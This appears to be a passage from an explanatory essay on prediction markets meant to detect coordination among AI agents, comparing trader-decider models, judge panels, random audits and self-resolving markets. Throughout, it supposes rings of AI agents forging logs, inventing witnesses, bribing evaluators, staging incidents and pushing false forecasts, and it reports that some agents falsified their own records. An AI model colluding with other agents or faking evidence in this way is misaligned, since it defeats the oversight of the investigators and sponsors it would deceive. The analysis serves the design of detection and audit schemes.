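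A named evaluator would be in much the same position as Fabian. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and their conclusions would have settled any contract tied to the investigation. A ring of AI agents could send each of them plausible objections, testimony from invented witnesses and forged logs. It could also press them to delay, because holders of "no" shares would be paid if the report missed the contract's deadline by even a day.

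### When traders decide the outcome

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse traders who can influence the event they bet on. Their model has two players, Alice and Bob. Each receives a private clue about some question and later casts a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes, so it pays $1 if both vote 1 and 50 cents if they disagree.

Before they vote, Alice can trade under Hanson's rule in a market that opens at 50 cents. Bob may trade after her, but there is a known chance that he stays out, in which case he votes honestly according to his clue. If he trades, he votes whichever way makes him the most money.

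Suppose b = $1,000 and Alice raises the price to p. Everyone can now tell that she will vote 1, since a higher payout can only help her. If Bob joins her, he pushes the price to $1 and votes 1 as well, which earns him

b ln(1/p).

He can also betray her by voting 0. The contract then pays 50 cents, so he moves the price back to 50 cents and earns

½ b ln(1/(4p(1 − p))).

The two amounts are equal when p is 80 cents. If Alice raises the price to 90 cents, Bob makes $105 by joining her and $511 by betraying her, and she loses the $511 he makes. So she stops at 80 cents and Bob joins her. She makes $470 and he makes $223, which together is the sponsor's whole subsidy of $693, with 68% going to Alice. They never exchange a message, because Bob can learn all he needs to know from the price. The final price of $1 forecasts the votes perfectly but gives no information about the question the votes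 were supposed to answer.

The other kind of equilibrium is informative. If Alice is sure that Bob won't trade, she has to predict how he will vote honestly. Suppose each clue is right 90% of the time, the question starts at even odds and her clue points to 1. She then expects Bob to vote 1 with 82% probability, so she moves the price to 91 cents, the average of 100% for her own vote and 82% for his. Anyone who knows the set-up can work out her clue from the price.

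The equilibrium depends mainly on how likely Bob is to trade. If clues are right 90% of the time, the price is informative only when the chance that he stays out is above about 96%. If clues are right 60% of the time, the threshold is 83%. So even a small chance that both deciders will trade can make collusion the better plan.

Adding outside traders would not help much. Chakraborty and Das show that those who trade before Alice only change the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob change nothing. Adding honest deciders who don't trade helps more, because Alice and Bob then control less of the result, but both kinds of equilibrium still exist.

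Copies of one AI model would be a poor choice for deciders who need to be honest. If one copy has a trading account and a reason to use it, the others probably do too, so the chance that "Bob" stays out may be far below 96%. The game fits hidden coordination only loosely, because it has two players who each move once, and real agents could be punished for what they do.

### Agents that cause or fake the event

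Agents that can bring about coordination, or the appearance of it, can profit most from the outcome that other traders think unlikely. With b = $1,000 and a price of 10 cents, a trader who can make "yes" certain can earn up to $2,303, while one who can make "no" certain can earn at most $105. A low price therefore gives agents interested only in money an incentive to coordinate or appear to.

Two agents from different companies could buy "yes" shares, exchange a few pointless, harmless messages that nobody had approved, and leave them where an evaluator would look. The contract would settle correctly, but the incident would have happened only because of the contract. A ring engaged in something more serious could stage a minor incident like this to settle the contract and keep investigators busy.

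Agents could also frame others by faking logs. This is a realistic concern because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records in July. Records that two organisations keep separately are harder to fake. A forger would have had to plant evidence at both companies to fake the matching credentials that tied OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack.

### Independent judges and paid evidence

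The obvious remedy is a judge with no stake in the contract. The sponsor can name a panel instead of one evaluator, forbid its members and their staff to trade, and have the companies promise the panel access before trading opens. These measures don't protect the panel from threats, and a ring could still bribe a member through an account that nobody can link to either of them.

Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review. Token holders would still vote first, but anyone who disputed the result could post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. Voters who backed a false answer would lose their stake. In the paper's simulations, deciding a vote takes 65% of the stake, so a contract on which a cheat could gain $1 million needs about $1.54 million of stake behind it to make cheating cost at least as much as it earns.

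Voters also need to be paid for checking the facts. Liu and colleagues estimate that $480 would be enough for 99% of the past disputes their system could handle, even if checking cost the average voter $4, or about 20 minutes of work. Investigating AI agents would cost far more, since three experts needed six days for the Hugging Face attack. The system also assumes each question has one correct answer, so it can't penalise voters fairly when the dispute is about what "coordinated" means.

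Paying informants would give the judge more evidence. But a reward for logs that show coordination also rewards forging them, or coordinating and then handing over the proof. A sponsor could limit this by paying only after a second, independent record had confirmed the evidence, and by refusing to pay anyone who took part in the coordination, though that would exclude the agents that know most about it.

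### Random audits

A sponsor could audit some contracts at random instead of depending on a lucky discovery. Suppose it lists 100 contracts, each on whether a particular group of agents coordinated during a given month. When trading closes, a public lottery selects five. Investigators examine those five groups thoroughly, and the five contracts settle on what they find. Traders in the other 95 get their money back.

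Traders would then price the chance that an audit finds coordination, and would no longer discount for coordination that nobody exposes. If audits never make mistakes, the fair price in the earlier example rises from 4 cents to 40, which matches the 40% chance of collusion. With b = $1,000, someone who knows about the collusion makes $916 only if the lottery selects her contract, so her expected profit is about $46. Raising b to $20,000 restores it to $916. The sponsor's average cost is no higher than if it audited everything with b = $1,000, because it pays out on only one contract in twenty.

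Under perfect audits, the ring can no longer profit from "no" shares by staying hidden, because it either gets its money back or loses. If it pushes the price from 40 cents to 10 with b = $20,000, it loses $27,726 whenever the lottery picks its contract, or $1,386 on average. A ring with a valuable secret might accept that loss. It would also have to guess which judges to bribe and which records to alter before it knew which contracts the lottery would pick.

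Real audits will miss some coordination. If they detect only half of it, the fair price falls to 20 cents, and a ring that knows how to escape detection can again profit from "no" shares. Tacit collusion may leave no trace in the logs. If a ring spans two companies, both have to open their records. An auditor searching a month of records for coordination that may not be there could also need much longer than the investigators of the July attack, who knew what had happened and when.

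### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose another approach, a market that needs no judge because it pays people for agreeing with a later forecast. Each participant in turn sees all the earlier forecasts and gives one probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants get a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one.

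If a participant moves the forecast from p to q and the final forecast is r, she receives

b [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

This is Hanson's rule with r in place of the true answer. Suppose the employee with the troubling logs raises the forecast from 10% to 40%, with b = $1,000. If later participants add their own evidence and the final forecast is 80%, she makes $1,028, whether or not anyone proves that the agents coordinated.

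Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium. The last participant has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of her own, so her estimate is a reasonable substitute for the truth. The proof assumes that the participants' information is independent given the truth, that they start from the same beliefs, and that each expects the others to be honest. Copies of one model violate the independence assumption because they make the same mistakes, and members of a colluding ring don't expect each other to be honest.

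A ring could exploit this design without any false evidence. If its members push the forecast from 40% back to 10% and keep it there until the market ends, the employee loses $226 and the member who reversed her forecast gains the same amount. A ring could make more money by raising a false alarm. If one member raised the forecast from 10% to 99% and the others repeated 99%, the market would pay the first member $2,225 even if no agents had coordinated. Random stopping makes it harder for the ring to place the last forecast, but a ring that controls 60% of the accounts still has a 60% chance of doing so if the accounts arrive in random order. Even an honest participant who comes last may not correct the result, because she assumes the earlier forecasts are honest and moves most of the way towards them.

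A sponsor could add random audits to this design, so that investigations settle some markets and the final forecast settles the rest. Ring members would then lose money whenever an audit contradicted their false forecast. With b = $1,000, the member who raised the forecast from 10% to 99% would lose about $4,500 if an audit found no coordination. That member would earn $2,225 in a market that wasn't audited, so auditing about a third of the markets would make the false forecast unprofitable on average.
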